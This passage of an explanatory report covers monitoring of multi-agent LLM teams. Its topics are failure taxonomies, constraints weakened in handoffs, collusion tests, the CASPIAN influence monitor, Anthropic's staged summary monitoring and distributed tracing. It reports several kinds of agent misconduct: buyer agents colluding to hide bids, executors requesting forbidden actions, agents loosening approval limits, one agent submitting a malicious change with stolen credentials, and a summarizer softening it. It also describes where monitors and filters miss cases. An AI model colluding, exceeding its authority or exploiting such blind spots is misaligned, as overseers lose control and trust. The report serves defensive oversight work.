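| Mismatched interpretations | The coder's note about skipping permission tests is for quick checks, but the tester applies it to the final check | The coder's reasoning when it wrote the note; the tester's use of the note |
| Withheld or lost information | The coder knows that long order histories load slowly, but nobody asks, and the tester tries only short ones | The coder's transcript; the tester's list of tests |
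| Unchallenged errors | The planner accepts a false test report because checking it is nobody's job | The report as received; the test program's own output |
| Conflicting actions on shared state | The coder saves version 42 while the tester is checking version 41 | The version in the test log; the version in the deployment log |
| Authority that widens as agents delegate | The user asks for a working download button; the planner tells the coder to change whatever it needs; the coder asks the deployer for access to all customer records | The user's request; the log of the access change |
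| Influence through shared memory | A note says the test site holds no real customer data; someone later loads real data; the tester trusts the note and posts the data in a public bug report | The memory's log of writes and reads; the test site's log of the data load |

Agents can often clear up mismatched interpretations if they see each other's explanations. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that such mismatches were among the easier errors to correct in debates where several agents answered a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revised their own. The tester, by contrast, sees the coder's note but never the reasoning behind it.

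An agent can miss information that no one is hiding. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own documents and access keys, and a directory of the other agents. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert's report as "not provided" when it had never contacted the agent that had the report. Only that other agent's files could show that the statement was false.

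A message can also lose information in transit. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed three required pieces of evidence from a message between two agents. The message was still valid, so the receiving agent accepted it, and the task later failed without warning. Comparing the sent and received versions would have exposed the loss.

An unchallenged error is only partly a between-agent failure. It starts inside one agent, but it persists because the team doesn't check it. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. Reliable checks happened only where the system forced them, such as when an automatic comparison rejected a faulty file until the agent that made it had fixed it.

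Other agents can also talk a correct agent out of its answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one such case. It also describes a chain in which the later agents gave a confident probability without checking the evidence they had received. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, a correct minority did worse in larger groups. It lost in 11% of debates among three agents and won in 8%, while among seven agents it lost in 18% and won in 2.5%.

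Evidence is thinnest for conflicting actions on shared state. Sarkar's log of a shared coding workspace preserved conflicting edits, but Pitre and colleagues did not study agents that work through shared files, and Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their agents no shared file system. The nearest cases are records that should agree but don't. After a simulated security incident, the agent in charge and the forensics agent reported different causes. Each report passed its own validation, so only comparing the two would have revealed the conflict.

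Shekkizhar and colleagues also saw authority change as agents delegated work. Agents dropped or loosened price ceilings, caps on contract renewals and approval requirements when they assigned subtasks. Some agents acted on approvals that had lapsed. In such cases, the last agent in the chain may follow its instructions exactly, so a monitor has to compare that agent's action with the original permission.

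Influence can also spread through shared services other than memory, like the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in 2026.

### What the counts mean

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known classification of these failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Comparing it with the three studies from October 2026 needs care because they counted different things.

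| Study | Cases | Who or what assigned the labels | What the percentages describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs of seven agent frameworks | People developed the modes on 150 runs; a language model labeled most of the rest | Failures in that collection |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates, out of 7,300 task runs | Language models, checked against people on 200 debates | Failed debates with a given label |
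| Shekkizhar and colleagues | Over 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios | Automatic tags and manual coding, checked against logs | They claim no rates |
| Zhou and colleagues | 15,882 faults inserted in the main experiment; 3,780 further runs on network faults | Programs that compared messages and followed their effects | What happens after a fault |

The labels are fairly consistent within each study. Cemri and colleagues' human annotators agreed with each other on 15 runs with a kappa of 0.88, and the model's labels agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Pitre and colleagues' automatic labels scored 0.91 out of 1 against human labels for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones.

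Consistent labels can still give a misleading frequency. Pitre and colleagues sorted failed debates into six categories that overlap:

| Category | Failed debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | 3,046 | 95% |
| Consensus and decision | 2,677 | 83% |
| Coordination and orchestration | 1,702 | 53% |
| Use of tools and evidence | 1,430 | 45% |
| Reasoning and understanding of the task | 1,390 | 43% |
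| Communication and deliberation | 456 | 14% |

The 95% figure is less informative than it looks. Nearly every debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct an error, so this label adds little beyond the fact that the debate failed.

The 456 debates with communication failures include 186 in which an agent contributed little, 156 with weakly challenged reasoning, 98 with mismatched interpretations and 29 with poor information sharing. Whether missing information is a rare or common problem depends on which categories one counts. Those 29 debates are 0.9% of all the failed debates, close to the 0.85% that Cemri and colleagues report for information withholding. But Pitre and colleagues placed another 300 debates, in which an agent ignored a tool's result or did not share it, under tools and evidence. They placed 393 under coordination because the agents' roles or access had left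 them short of information or poorly coordinated.

An error's frequency among failures also doesn't show whether it is a useful warning sign. Pitre and colleagues labeled 500 successful debates as well, and 91% contained at least one error. Communication errors appeared in 35% of successes and 18% of comparable failures. This difference doesn't show that such errors help, because the model that labeled the successes had different instructions and reported more minor problems. But a monitor that raised an alarm at every communication error would interrupt many debates that would have succeeded. Persistent use of a wrong interpretation was a much better warning sign, appearing in 8% of successes and 60% of failures.

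Shekkizhar and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures, so their runs show which failures can occur. Seven of their 20 failure modes have no counterpart in MAST, including inconsistent records and collusion. MAST is based on teams that shared an orchestrator and workspace, where some of these problems cannot arise or are hard to notice.

Zhou and colleagues chose how often to insert faults, so their results describe how much damage a fault does once it has happened. In the main experiment, 80% of faults ended in a failed task. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 21% were silent, meaning the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The silent share was 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing, and zero when the final evidence never arrived. Some tasks counted as failures because required evidence was missing, even if the answer was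 right, so a team that cares only about the answer would count fewer failures.

In the 3,780 further runs, the receiving agent's experience often did not reveal what had gone wrong on the network. Of the 3,600 runs with a fault, 36% showed none of the symptoms the researchers tracked. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58% of its runs and as a timeout in the other 42%. Several other faults also caused timeouts. An operator therefore needs network records as well as the agent's transcript to find the cause.

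A team with an extra path that took the worker's evidence straight to the agent making the decision completed 53% of faulty runs, compared with about 3% for teams without that path. But the extra path mostly removed visible failures. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs in a matched comparison, and made up about half of the failures that remained. A team that adds a backup path therefore still has to check the content of its messages.

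### Watching the edges

The monitor can be very simple once an operator knows which records should agree. To catch the release of version 42, it only has to compare two version numbers before the deployment tool acts. But the operator has to think of each such rule in advance.

A monitor can also learn patterns from how agents respond to one another. Pitre and colleagues trained a monitor to predict, a round ahead, when a group would agree too early. It used the agents' answers, their stated confidence and how both changed, but none of the message text. It warned in time in 69% of the debates that ended in early agreement, although four in ten of its warnings were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.57 for a language model that read all the messages. The language model could answer only yes or no, however, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure.

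Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, go further and estimate how strongly each agent influences each of the others. Their monitor looks for influence that grows and reinforces itself as it spreads. After every turn, it does the following:

1. It considers every pair of agents that could influence each other through messages, shared memory, tools or execution (how the agents' steps run).
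2. For each pair and channel, it estimates how much the first agent's activity helps to predict the second agent's behavior, beyond what the second agent's own past already predicts. In symbols, the influence of agent i on agent j is I(u; v | h), where u summarizes i's activity, v summarizes j's behavior, h is a running average of j's earlier behavior, and I is the information that u gives about v once h is known.
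3. It combines the channels into one table, with a row and a column for each agent. It then scales the entries so that an orchestrator doesn't stand out merely because it talks to everyone.
4. It calculates two numbers from the table, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence.
5. It starts to watch for an attack when λ₁ and the sum λ₁ + λ₂ both rise while the gap, 1 − λ₂/λ₁, shrinks. A shrinking gap means that separate patterns of influence are becoming linked.

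Suppose λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.3 to 0.72. The sum grows from 1.3 to 1.92 and the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.4, so CASPIAN starts monitoring. It raises an alarm at once if there is also a sufficiently strong path through the team and the influence has either changed abruptly or spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits three turns (1/0.4, rounded up) and raises the alarm if the signs hold in at least half of them and the influence has changed abruptly or spread over several channels.

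As the paper defines it, the test for an abrupt change adds nothing, because any fall in the gap passes it. The test requires the relative rise in λ₂/λ₁ to exceed the fall in the gap. The gap falls by exactly as much as the ratio rises, and dividing that rise by the earlier ratio, which is below 1, always gives a larger number. In the example, the gap falls by 0.3 and the relative rise is 1. Venkatesh and colleagues report better results with this test than without it, so their program may use a different rule.

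They tested CASPIAN on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each in four agent frameworks. They also measured what happens when the monitor receives fewer channels:

| What the monitor receives | AUROC | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 0.806 | 61% | 61% |
| Messages, memory and tools | 0.883 | 75% | 71% |
| Messages, memory, tools and execution | 0.906 | 79% | 74% |

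The monitor missed 39% of attacks when it saw only messages, compared with 21% when it had all four channels. An attack can enter through a tool's output or a shared memory and affect several agents before any of them mentions it in a message. The researchers added memory and tools together, so the table does not show how much each contributed.

In AutoGen, one of the frameworks, a language model did worse than CASPIAN even after reading the full record of the run. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for CASPIAN during the run.

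These results apply mainly to failures that start in one place and spread, because each attack scenario planted something harmful and CASPIAN measured what followed. The release of the untested version involves no growing influence, so CASPIAN would probably miss it. In 73% to 86% of cases, CASPIAN also correctly identified the agent where the attack began, but the release of the untested version has no such agent.

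"Influence" here means prediction, which is weaker than causation. If the coder and the tester both react to the same change in the file store, one may appear to influence the other. The operator also has to supply all four kinds of record, which usually come from different layers.

### Collusion

Agents collude when they secretly coordinate against the people they work for, or against a rule that relies on them acting independently. In the software team, the coder and the tester might agree that the tester will approve whatever the coder writes, and the planner would then receive ordinary reports of passed tests.

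Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for collusion in a simulated car market where each buyer's agent was supposed to negotiate separately. When the instructions encouraged collusion, some models colluded in almost every market and others consistently refused. No model colluded without such instructions. In one run, a buyer's agent asked another to hold back its offer so that the seller would not see competing bids. To the seller, this would look like weak demand. The plan was obvious from the messages between the buyers' agents, and a language model that scored collusion from 1 to 10 gave a 9 to each of the two colluding agents and a 1 to each of the two that refused.

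Those agents wrote openly about what they were doing. If agents agree through a channel that nobody records, or in words that look innocent, a monitor has to go by what they do. It could have a second tester check a sample of the coder's work and compare how often each tester approves it. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but it could just mean that one tester is less careful. Agreement would prove little either, since agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, as Reid and colleagues warn.

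CASPIAN was good at detecting attacks that made agents act together, with AUROC values from 0.86 to 0.96 depending on the framework and benchmark. But outsiders planted those attacks, and neither study gives a detection rate for agents that start colluding on their own and try to hide it.

Operators can also limit what collusion achieves. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, deceptive buyers lost to honest ones because, under the rules, the item went to the highest authorized bid. In the software team, an ordinary program could run the tests and block any version that fails them, whatever the coder and the tester had agreed.

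## What handoffs lose and how to carry it across

A handoff can preserve the subject of an instruction but turn a requirement into a recommendation. Suppose the tester finds that the coder has left a working access key in the code of version 43, where any visitor to the test site could copy it. The tester reports, "Do not deploy until the key is replaced." The planner condenses several reports into one assignment, and the deployer reads, "Put version 43 on the test site. Key replacement recommended." The deployer releases version 43 and passes the recommendation on to the user.

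A monitor that searches the deployer's instructions for a mention of the key will find one, but the instructions won't show that a condition has turned into advice.

### Why agents pass summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the program around it resends the agent's history with every call. Suppose the coder's transcript is 100,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, usually less than a word) and the tester makes 50 calls. Forwarding the whole transcript would make the tester's model process five million more tokens, although providers usually charge less for repeated text. Models also tend to lose track of their task when the context gets long. The coder may also have read passwords or customer records that the tester has no reason to see.

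A short handoff is often better for the agent that receives it. The deployer, for example, needs very little of the tester's work to run the deployment tool, but a monitor needs any evidence that the deployer shouldn't run it.

### The data-processing inequality

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what a monitor can learn from a handoff. Let X be the fact that matters, here whether the tester ordered a stop. Let T be the tester's transcript, H the handoff that agents write from it, and V the verdict of a monitor that reads only H. The mutual information I(X; T) measures how much T reveals about X. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Then

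I(X; V) ≤ I(X; H) ≤ I(X; T)

A monitor that reads the whole transcript can always do at least as well as one that reads only the handoff, because it could write the same handoff from the transcript and apply the other monitor's rule to it. By the same argument, the total variation distance ε between good and bad cases can shrink at a handoff but never grow, and a later summary cannot recover what an earlier one lost.

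Suppose half of the tester's findings about keys are orders to stop and half are only advice. The planner passes on one stop order in five and writes "key replacement recommended" for every other finding. The tester's transcript shows whether a finding is a stop order, so it carries one bit of information about that distinction. The handoff carries about 0.11 bits, and ε falls from 1 to 0.2. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best possible monitor of the handoff would detect 24% of the stop orders.

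The inequality applies only if the monitor receives nothing but the handoff. A monitor that also receives the tester's report, or the log of the service that issues keys, can have more information. The inequality also describes the best possible monitor, and real ones sometimes do better with a good summary than with a long transcript they process poorly.

### How constraints weaken in a handoff

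Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how often handoffs weaken a constraint that an earlier agent has correctly identified. Their August 2026 study used invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. Each task had an unmet condition, typically a missing approval, and a source record that fixed which actions it ruled out. Every run had three steps:

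1. A reviewer with the full record identified the unmet condition.
2. A model wrote a handoff, in a way that varied between test conditions.
3. An executor chose an action. It saw the handoff and the goal but not the full policy or the state of the approvals.

The reviewer identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 runs of the main comparison, and the source permissions never changed, so any weakening had to come from the handoff. In the table, a restriction has lost its force if the handoff presents it as a caveat, postpones it or omits details needed to act on it.

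| What the handoff did with the restriction | Runs | Restriction lost its force | Executor requested a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 72 | 97% | 32% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 120 | 77% | 61% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 72 | 76% | 33% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65% | 29% |
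| Cited a similar past case or exception | 120 | 38% | 24% |
| Compressed it but kept the record's structure | 72 | 28% | 0% |

In one example, the reviewer noted that a vendor summary needed security approval before it was sent. In the handoff, the approval was described as a formality that should not block the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

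Leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden requests as compression over several steps, even though compression weakened nearly every restriction. This may be because an agent told to sort out an approval takes that as permission to decide.

Handoffs can weaken restrictions before any executor misbehaves. In a further comparison with 48 runs per condition, light summaries weakened 25% of restrictions and led to no forbidden actions. Ordinary two-step handoffs weakened all of them, and 54% of those runs ended in a forbidden request. The number of steps, the wording and the format all changed together, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the worse results.

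These rates do not measure how often real teams lose constraints, because the test conditions pushed the writer toward weak handoffs and the executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and caveats as non-binding. The models also differed widely. Averaged over all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini weakened 23% of restrictions and never requested a forbidden action, while one configuration of DeepSeek's V4-Pro weakened 65% and requested forbidden actions in 58% of runs.

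The evidence that handoffs weaken restrictions is stronger than the evidence about forbidden actions. Five other models classified 240 handoffs with the condition hidden. By majority vote, the restriction was inactive in 90% of the altered handoffs and 2% of the preserved ones. The overall difference in forbidden actions becomes inconclusive if the labels could be off by 15 percentage points.

### When a check hides the loss

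Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them already degraded. One left the handoff unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting. The other restored the full description of the restriction to the handoff. The researchers ran each handoff through two versions of the executor, which gave 128 runs per condition.

| Remedy | Handoffs that kept the restriction's force | Executor recognized the restriction | Executor requested a forbidden action |
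|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | 85% |
| Authorization check | 5% | 77% | 2% |
| Restored description | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The check prevented nearly all the forbidden actions, and stricter versions prevented all of them, but no version improved the handoffs. A team that measured only final actions would conclude that its agents were communicating well, even though 95% of the handoffs still misrepresented the restriction.

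The hidden loss matters because other agents and people may use the same record. Suppose the deployer checks for authorization, finds none and doesn't release version 43, but the planner's note that key replacement is "recommended" stays in the file store. An agent that doesn't check for authorization could later read the note and release the version. An auditor who read the note would think the tester had only advised key replacement.

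A monitor on the deployer would raise no alarm in the first week because the outcome was safe. Comparing the tester's report with the planner's assignment allows a monitor to detect the loss whatever the deployer does. Operators should therefore count weakened handoffs separately from harmful actions.

Another test by Sun and colleagues suggests that the most important words to keep in a handoff are those stating that the restriction blocks the action. With 64 fresh handoffs per experimental condition, restoring only that statement cut forbidden requests from 81% to zero, while restoring only the unmet condition left them at 73%. The deployer in the software team similarly has the information that someone should replace the key, but not the words "do not deploy".

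### Ways to carry a constraint across

A structured handoff has required fields, and the program rejects it if any are empty. The study describes a blocking constraint with four fields: whether it stops the action, what has to happen first, who is responsible for it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. Someone has to design fields for each kind of constraint, and these four would not suit a promise to deliver by Friday, for example. A complete handoff can also be wrong, because the program will accept "advisory" in the first field even when the constraint is blocking. Even the compressed handoffs that kept the record's structure weakened 28% of restrictions.

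The program can carry a constraint as data so that later agents can't reword it. The tester creates the record once, and the program attaches it to every later handoff about that version. Agents can add comments but cannot edit it. The closest evidence comes from the runs that carried the restriction forward directly, in which no executor requested a forbidden action. Someone must decide which tasks a constraint applies to and who can lift it, because a constraint that nobody lifts will keep blocking releases after someone has replaced the key. The program would also preserve a constraint that was mistaken or that an outsider had planted. The deployer could still ignore the record unless the deployment tool also reads it and blocks the release.

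Links to source records let a reader check a claim against the original. They take up little space in the handoff, but the team has to store the originals, keep old versions and decide who may open them. Agents may not use the links, since the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied never went back to a source to check another agent's claim. Monitors and auditors are more likely to benefit, especially if identifiers connect the records automatically.

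The receiver can also confirm what it has understood. Before acting, the deployer states what it will do and under what conditions, and a program or another model compares this with the tester's original finding. This adds at least one model call and some delay to each handoff. The check is useless if it compares the statement with the planner's assignment instead, because the deployer will accurately repeat the weakened version. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee correct behavior. The executor, for example, acknowledged the missing approval and then asked to send the summary.

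All these remedies depend on some agent or program handling the constraint properly. Giving the monitor the original context avoids this, because the handoff no longer limits what the monitor can detect. But it takes more computation and exposes more private data, and real monitors can struggle with long records. In tests Anthropic reported in April 2026, a monitor flagged 87% of runs on 20 hard cases. This fell to 63% with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before the relevant part, and to 32% with another 200,000 after it. Anthropic considers the last test less like its real setup, in which the monitor runs many times over one transcript. Giving the monitor the original context also doesn't change the deployer's instructions, so the team still has to repair the handoff.

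A monitor could compare the handoff with the original constraint and open the full transcript only when the two conflict. This gives the monitor less to read, but it misses any constraint that the tester never recorded as one.

A team can impose these rules only on agents it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems governed by one organization, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. If the software team rented its tester from another company, it would need that company's agreement to fill in the fields and keep the source records. If the tester were an unknown agent on the open internet, the team might have to treat the whole handoff as an unverified claim.

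### A handoff record for version 43

The following record combines several of these remedies. The surrounding program creates it when the planner gives the deployer its assignment.

| Field | Content | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Put version 43 on the test site | Planner |
| User's limit | "Put the feature on the test site only" | User |
| Status | Blocked: do not deploy | Program, once the tester confirms the condition |
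| Condition | Someone has replaced the exposed access key and removed it from the code | Tester |
| Responsible | User replaces the key; coder removes it from the code; tester confirms both | Tester |
| Allowed meanwhile | Ask the user to replace the key; leave the current version running | Tester |
| Sources | User's request in the session record; tester's report on version 43 | Nobody |
| Planner's summary | "Download button is ready. Key replacement recommended." | Planner |
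| Deployer's confirmation | "I will not deploy version 43 until the tester confirms that the key is gone." | Deployer |

The planner's summary is as weak as before, but the deployment tool now reads the status field and blocks the release. A monitor can also compare the summary with the status and flag that the planner turned a stop into a suggestion. The team can then correct the planner's instructions before a similar error reaches a less protected task.

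Removing the key from the code produces a new version, perhaps version 44. The program then has to apply the constraint to that version until the tester has checked it. If the program tied the constraint only to version 43, the planner could order the release of version 44 while the old key still worked.

### Summaries for human reviewers

People who supervise many agents also depend on handoffs, because they can't read every transcript. One answer is the staged summarizing that Anthropic developed for models that operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, presents this method as early research with room to improve.

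Anthropic now uses staged summaries to monitor its own staff's use of its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the description in the company's August 2026 risk report:

1. Claude models read a large share of the agents' work and flag suspicious parts.
2. A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm.
3. A summarization tool picks out the most worrying actions that remain.
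4. Researchers review about 50 transcripts a week by hand and pursue the serious cases.

The researchers can open the transcripts that reach them, so the main risk is that a serious case never reaches them. In Anthropic's April report, the second stage removed 95% of the flags from one monitor, and about 30 summaries a week from that monitor reached a researcher. When Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise among a day's traffic, the second stage surfaced four. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and Anthropic also said it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real problems they then missed.

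The April report also describes two real misses. Claude Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The first stage correctly flagged both incidents, but the second stage, much like the planner with the stop order, did not pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrated on the most worrying pathways to catastrophe.

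In the August figures, according to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but lost most of the true cases in two of the tests. He thinks this would probably be acceptable if the losses were random, but worrying if they followed a pattern. A filter that dropped half of all real cases at random would miss all ten instances of a repeated behavior only about once in a thousand times, but if it always dropped that kind of behavior, a person would never see it, however often it recurred. The two deletions in April suggest a pattern, since both were harmful accidents that did not fit the priority list.

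He also objects to the list of things the monitors look for, such as deception, sabotage and weakened security. He would add anything the monitor cannot interpret. That would reveal kinds of problems nobody had thought to list, though researchers would also have more harmless oddities to read.

He also objects that Anthropic did not notice real intrusions during its security evaluations until it searched old transcripts. This bears more on coverage than on summaries, because in April the pipeline did not cover most evaluations. Anthropic found the last of the four incidents while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes later changes to its containment and monitoring systems.

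A model that writes summaries may also describe another model's conduct too favorably. METR encountered this when it used OpenAI's models to read transcripts from the July 2026 incident. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless-sounding description. The model summarizing this did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive, and METR considered the summary substantially misleading. A second model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific evidence that either model had done this on purpose.

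In its April report, Anthropic says Claude models are unlikely to deliberately cover for one another. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioral tests, and chose a substantial minority of them by methods that did not depend on a model's score. They found few important misses in the monitoring and scoring, and no signs of deliberate tampering. They also put models in situations where a misaligned monitor might be tempted to overlook another's misconduct, and saw nothing worrying. Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were small, probably not very realistic and mostly graded by another Claude model.

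The remedies for handoffs between agents work here too. A program can copy the exact tool call that set off the alarm into the summary, along with a link to the transcript. Reviewers can read a random sample of transcripts drawn before any model filters them, which is the most direct way to discover what the filters discard. The operator can plant known bad cases at the start of the process, count how many reach a person, and repeat the test whenever the filters change. These all take reviewers' time, which the summaries are meant to save.

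Outside reviewers may be one stage further from the transcripts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the August report. The reviewers could judge the report's arguments, but without the transcripts they could not check what the filters and summaries had left out. METR expects different terms for future reviews, following an Anthropic announcement of greater access for independent evaluators.

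## Joining the agents' records with distributed tracing

A monitor must match the planner's assignment and the tester's report to the same task before it can compare them. Distributed tracing makes this possible by sending identifiers with each message, a practice called context propagation. Each program stores the identifiers with its own records, so anyone with access to the logs can join the records later. Engineers developed the method for large web services, long before language-model agents existed.

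### From event order to traces

Clocks on different machines disagree slightly, so timestamps can't always prove which of two events came first. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined "happened before" without clocks, using three rules:

1. If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
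3. If a happened before b, and b happened before c, then a happened before c.

If a happened before b, a could have influenced b, though it may not have. If neither happened before the other, neither could have influenced the other.

These rules can settle whether the software team's release came after its tests, even if the tester and the deployer don't share a clock. The tester finished the tests before sending its report, the planner received the report before ordering the release, and the deployer received the order before carrying it out. Programs can record this order with counters. Each process raises its counter between events and attaches the value to every message, and the receiver moves its own counter past that value. If the tester sends its report at 6, the planner receives it at 7 or later and sends the order at 8 or later. The deployer then receives the order at 9 or later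 and carries out the release at 10 or later. A higher number doesn't by itself show that one event came after another, because the two events may be unrelated.

Counters don't show which task an event belongs to. *X-Trace* (Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, 2007) presented a framework that attaches three identifiers to each message: one for the whole task, one for the current operation and one for the operation that caused it. The identifiers travel inside the message, so they follow the same path as the work. The detailed reports travel separately, so a network failure that stops the message doesn't necessarily stop the reports. Each organization keeps its own reports and decides what to share. If the software team rented its tester from another company, that company could keep its transcripts private and still look up the ones for a disputed task.

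Google put a similar design into daily use across its services. In *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) describe a trace as a tree of spans, each recording one timed operation. Each span has its own identifier, its parent's identifier and a trace identifier shared by every span in the task. The tracing code is in a few libraries that nearly all of Google's programs use, so most programmers never have to think about it.

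Most current tools build on two open standards. OpenTelemetry provides conventions and software libraries for producing spans. *Trace Context* (2021), from the web standards body W3C, defines a header that carries the identifiers between programs from different vendors.

### One request as a trace

Suppose again that the planner drops the words "test site only" and the deployer releases version 41 to the public. The main spans would be as follows, leaving out replies and most model calls:

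| Span | Parent | Where the program records it | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Planner | Handle the user's request, from arrival to final answer |
| 2 | 1 | Planner | Call the model for a plan |
| 3 | 1 | Planner | Send the coding assignment |
| 4 | 3 | Coder | Receive the assignment and carry it out |
| 5 | 4 | Coder | Save version 41 in the file store |
| 6 | 4 | Coder | Save a note on how to run the tests |
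| 7 | 1 | Planner | Send the testing assignment |
| 8 | 7 | Tester | Receive the assignment and carry it out |
| 9 | 8 | Tester | Read the coder's note |
| 10 | 8 | Tester | Run the tests |
| 11 | 1 | Planner | Send the release order |
| 12 | 11 | Deployer | Receive the order and carry it out |
| 13 | 12 | Deployer | Call the deployment tool with "version 41" and "public" |
| 14 | 13 | Deployment tool | Copy version 41 to the public site |

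A real trace is longer. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-agent database assistant as a test system, and one run of it produced 64 spans.

The release order in span 11 would carry a header like this:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The first two characters give the version of the format. The next 32 are the trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the task, and the 16 after that identify span 11. The final "01" means the sender may have recorded this trace. When the order arrives, the deployer's program creates span 12, copies the trace identifier and stores span 11 as the parent. When the program calls the deployment tool, it sends the same trace identifier with span 13's identifier.

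A monitor that detects the public release in span 14 can then follow the parent spans through 13, 12 and 11 to span 1. If the team stores the user's request with span 1, the monitor can find the words "test site only" and raise an alarm. The header contains only identifiers, so the deployer's instructions still lack those words.

### Where the chain breaks

A program that doesn't support the W3C standard may discard the header, although the standard requires any tracing program that receives one to send it on with its own requests. If the deployer's program discarded it, the deployment tool would start a new trace, and the monitor could not link the release to the user. At Google, 73 applications out of thousands needed extra code to pass the identifiers on correctly, and a few others used communication libraries that Dapper did not support. Agent teams are often less uniform, and each of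 Zhang and colleagues' five test systems combines agents from three frameworks. The surrounding program, rather than the model, should handle the header, because a model may make a mistake when copying 32 random characters.

One agent can influence another through a shared file that doesn't carry the trace identifiers. In the table, the coder's note (span 6) and the tester's reading of it (span 9) belong to the same trace, but no chain of parents leads from one to the other. If the tester read the note during a later task, the two spans would be in different traces. In Lamport's example of this problem, someone enters a request on one computer, then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may place the second request first because it has no record of the call. One of his remedies is for the caller to pass on the first request's timestamp.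 Similarly, the file store can save the writer's identifiers with each version of a file, and the reader's span can store a link to them. The link shows that the tester read the note, but not that the note changed what the tester did.

A span has only one parent, which is a problem when requests are merged. Suppose a queue collects five bug reports and gives them to the coder as a single job. If the coder's span has one report as its parent, the other four appear to have led to no work. Fonseca and colleagues say their tree structure can't naturally represent merged requests. OpenTelemetry lets a span link to spans other than its parent, so the coder's span could link to all five reports, provided the program that manages the queue keeps their identifiers.

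Agents can also break traces by deciding separately which ones to keep. Suppose each of five agents randomly keeps its part of 10% of tasks. The chance that all five keep their parts of a given task is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. To avoid this, Sigelman and colleagues use a fixed formula to turn the trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1, and keep a span only if its number is below a threshold. Every span in a trace has the same identifier, so a threshold of 0.1 keeps 10% of traces, each complete.

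| Share of tasks with | Agents decide separately | All decide by trace identifier |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents' parts | 0.001% | 10% |
| Both the planner's and the deployer's parts | 1% | 10% |
| At least one agent's part | 41% | 10% |

With separate decisions, an operator who looks up a task will often find part of its trace but almost never all of it. Out of a million tasks, about ten would have complete traces, compared with 100,000 under the shared rule.

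Even complete traces are of limited use for oversight if the team discards 90% of them. Google could keep as few as one trace in 1,024 because it was mostly looking for slow services, and a pattern that matters in a busy service recurs thousands of times. Sampling at that rate would probably miss an unauthorized release that happened only once. Google also sampled because tracing every request to a web search cluster raised the average response time by 16%. Agents usually handle far fewer requests, and Dapper took about 200 nanoseconds to create a span, which is negligible beside a model call that lasts seconds.

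Storing the text costs more. The median full trace in Zhang and colleagues' dataset was about 108,000 tokens long. A team could keep every span's identifiers, times and status, and delete the longer texts sooner. It could also wait until a task ends and keep only the traces that contain an error, but then it would discard the trace of the mistaken public release, because every operation in it succeeded.

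### Adapting tracing to agents

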